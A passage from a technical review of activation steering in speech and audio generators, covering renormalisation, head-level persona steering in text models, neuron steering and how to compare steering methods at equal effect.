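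### Restoring the length changes little

A different way to limit the damage is renormalisation, which rescales each steered activation to its original length:

h″ = (h + αv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h + αv‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. EmoSteer-TTS, the accent study and *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* all rescale the activation this way. Rescaling prevents steering from making the activation longer, but it multiplies every number in the activation by the same factor, so it cannot change the direction. An activation that steering has turned by 27 degrees is still turned by 27 degrees after rescaling.

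Rescaling also makes little difference when the push is small, because a perpendicular push a tenth as long as the activation lengthens it by only 0.5%. A perpendicular push twice as long as the activation makes it 2.2 times as long, so whatever later layers add to the residual stream has less than half its usual influence on the activation's direction. Rescaling restores that influence, but the activation still points mostly along the steering vector.

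This fits the speaking-rate experiments of Verdini and colleagues, in which rescaling didn't prevent the failures.

### Attention heads in text models

The best evidence for narrow steering comes from work on text models, in *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers suspected that adding a vector to the residual stream amplifies unrelated information, because the stream combines the outputs of every earlier layer. They therefore looked for the attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention component) that produce a persona.

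They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and six personas, including "evil", "sycophantic" and "humorous".

1. Compute a difference in means for each persona at every layer. In both models, its direction changed sharply after one attention component and then stayed stable.
2. Within that component, calculate how much each head contributes to the persona vector. The same three heads stood out for every persona.
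3. Steer only those three heads, each with its own difference in means.

To check that the high-scoring heads matter, the researchers switched them off in several layers while prompting the model to adopt the persona. In Qwen, this removed much of the persona but left coherence and general knowledge intact. Switching off random heads had no such effect.

They then compared five places to steer. GPT-4.1-mini rated the strength of the persona and the coherence of the text from 0 to 100. For each place, they varied the steering strength and found the strongest persona they could get while keeping coherence at or above a given level. The final score is the average of these maximum persona ratings over coherence levels from 80 upwards. This makes the comparison fair, because a method cannot score higher just by steering more weakly.

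In Qwen, steering the three heads scored best in 11 of 12 tests, which covered adding and removing each persona. For adding humour, it scored 60.7, compared with 29.6 for steering the residual stream after attention and 17.8 for steering it after the whole layer. In Llama, steering the heads scored best in 9 of 12 tests, but steering the residual stream after attention worked better for adding the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. Harmful behaviour may depend on more of the network than style does.

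Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. Such a test can miss damage that is obvious to a reader, just as WER and emotion scores can miss damage in audio.

A literature search found no repeat of this experiment on a speech generator. The closest studies each lack part of it:

- In MusicGen, *SMITIN* steers individual heads, but its output is music.
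- Glazer and colleagues describe a version of their method that adds the difference between a recording and silence to selected heads, but their models only choose answers to questions.
- In *CoCoEmo*, Wang and colleagues steer the combined output of all the heads in a layer, after finding that emotions are easiest to tell apart there.

Zhao and colleagues steer individual neurons, which are even smaller units than heads. While an audio-language model speaks, they multiply the activity of selected neurons in its feed-forward components by 1 + α. Selecting too few neurons missed much of the emotion, while selecting too many included neurons with more general functions. In Qwen2.5-Omni, moderate strengths gave the best balance, and stronger ones badly damaged the wording. The researchers measured this damage in the model's written text, so it had already affected the choice of words before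 a listener heard any audio.

### Comparing methods at equal effect

No published speech study adjusts narrow and global steering to have the same effect on an attribute and then compares the damage to the sound. Du and colleagues come closest, because their two methods happened to produce similar emotion scores, and neither did consistently less damage. But they tested each method at only one strength in that comparison. They also left emotion scores out of their strong-steering test, so it can't show which method does less damage for the same effect.

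*A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* also reports similar emotional effects from steering either stage of CosyVoice2, but the stages are different networks, so this doesn't compare narrow and global interventions in the same network. In the music model Ace-Step, steering a few layers gave a better trade-off between the effect and preservation of the original than steering all layers. That comparison did not test features or heads.

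Verdini and colleagues used a suitable procedure to compare two ways of applying the same speaking-rate vector, adding a constant vector and setting the coordinate. They found the strength at which each method reached a target of 1.25 or 0.75 times the normal rate, then measured the damage on 20 new sentences in five voices. The better method at these moderate targets depended on the model, although adding a constant vector had been much worse in all three models at a fixed, strong setting. An advantage at one strength can therefore disappear when both methods only have to produce the effect a user wants.

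The same procedure would work for emotion in CosyVoice2. Its language model is based on Qwen2.5, the model family in which Izawa and colleagues found their three heads. Researchers could build a global vector, a feature vector and a set of head vectors from the same recordings, and adjust each until all three methods made the speech equally sad. They could then compare WER, speaker similarity and naturalness at several levels of sadness, since one method might be better for mild changes and another for strong ones.

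Listeners should judge when different methods produce equal levels of emotion. In Du and colleagues' test, random features came within 0.02 of the global vector on the automatic score for anger, so two methods could match on that score even if only one produced speech that sounds emotional.
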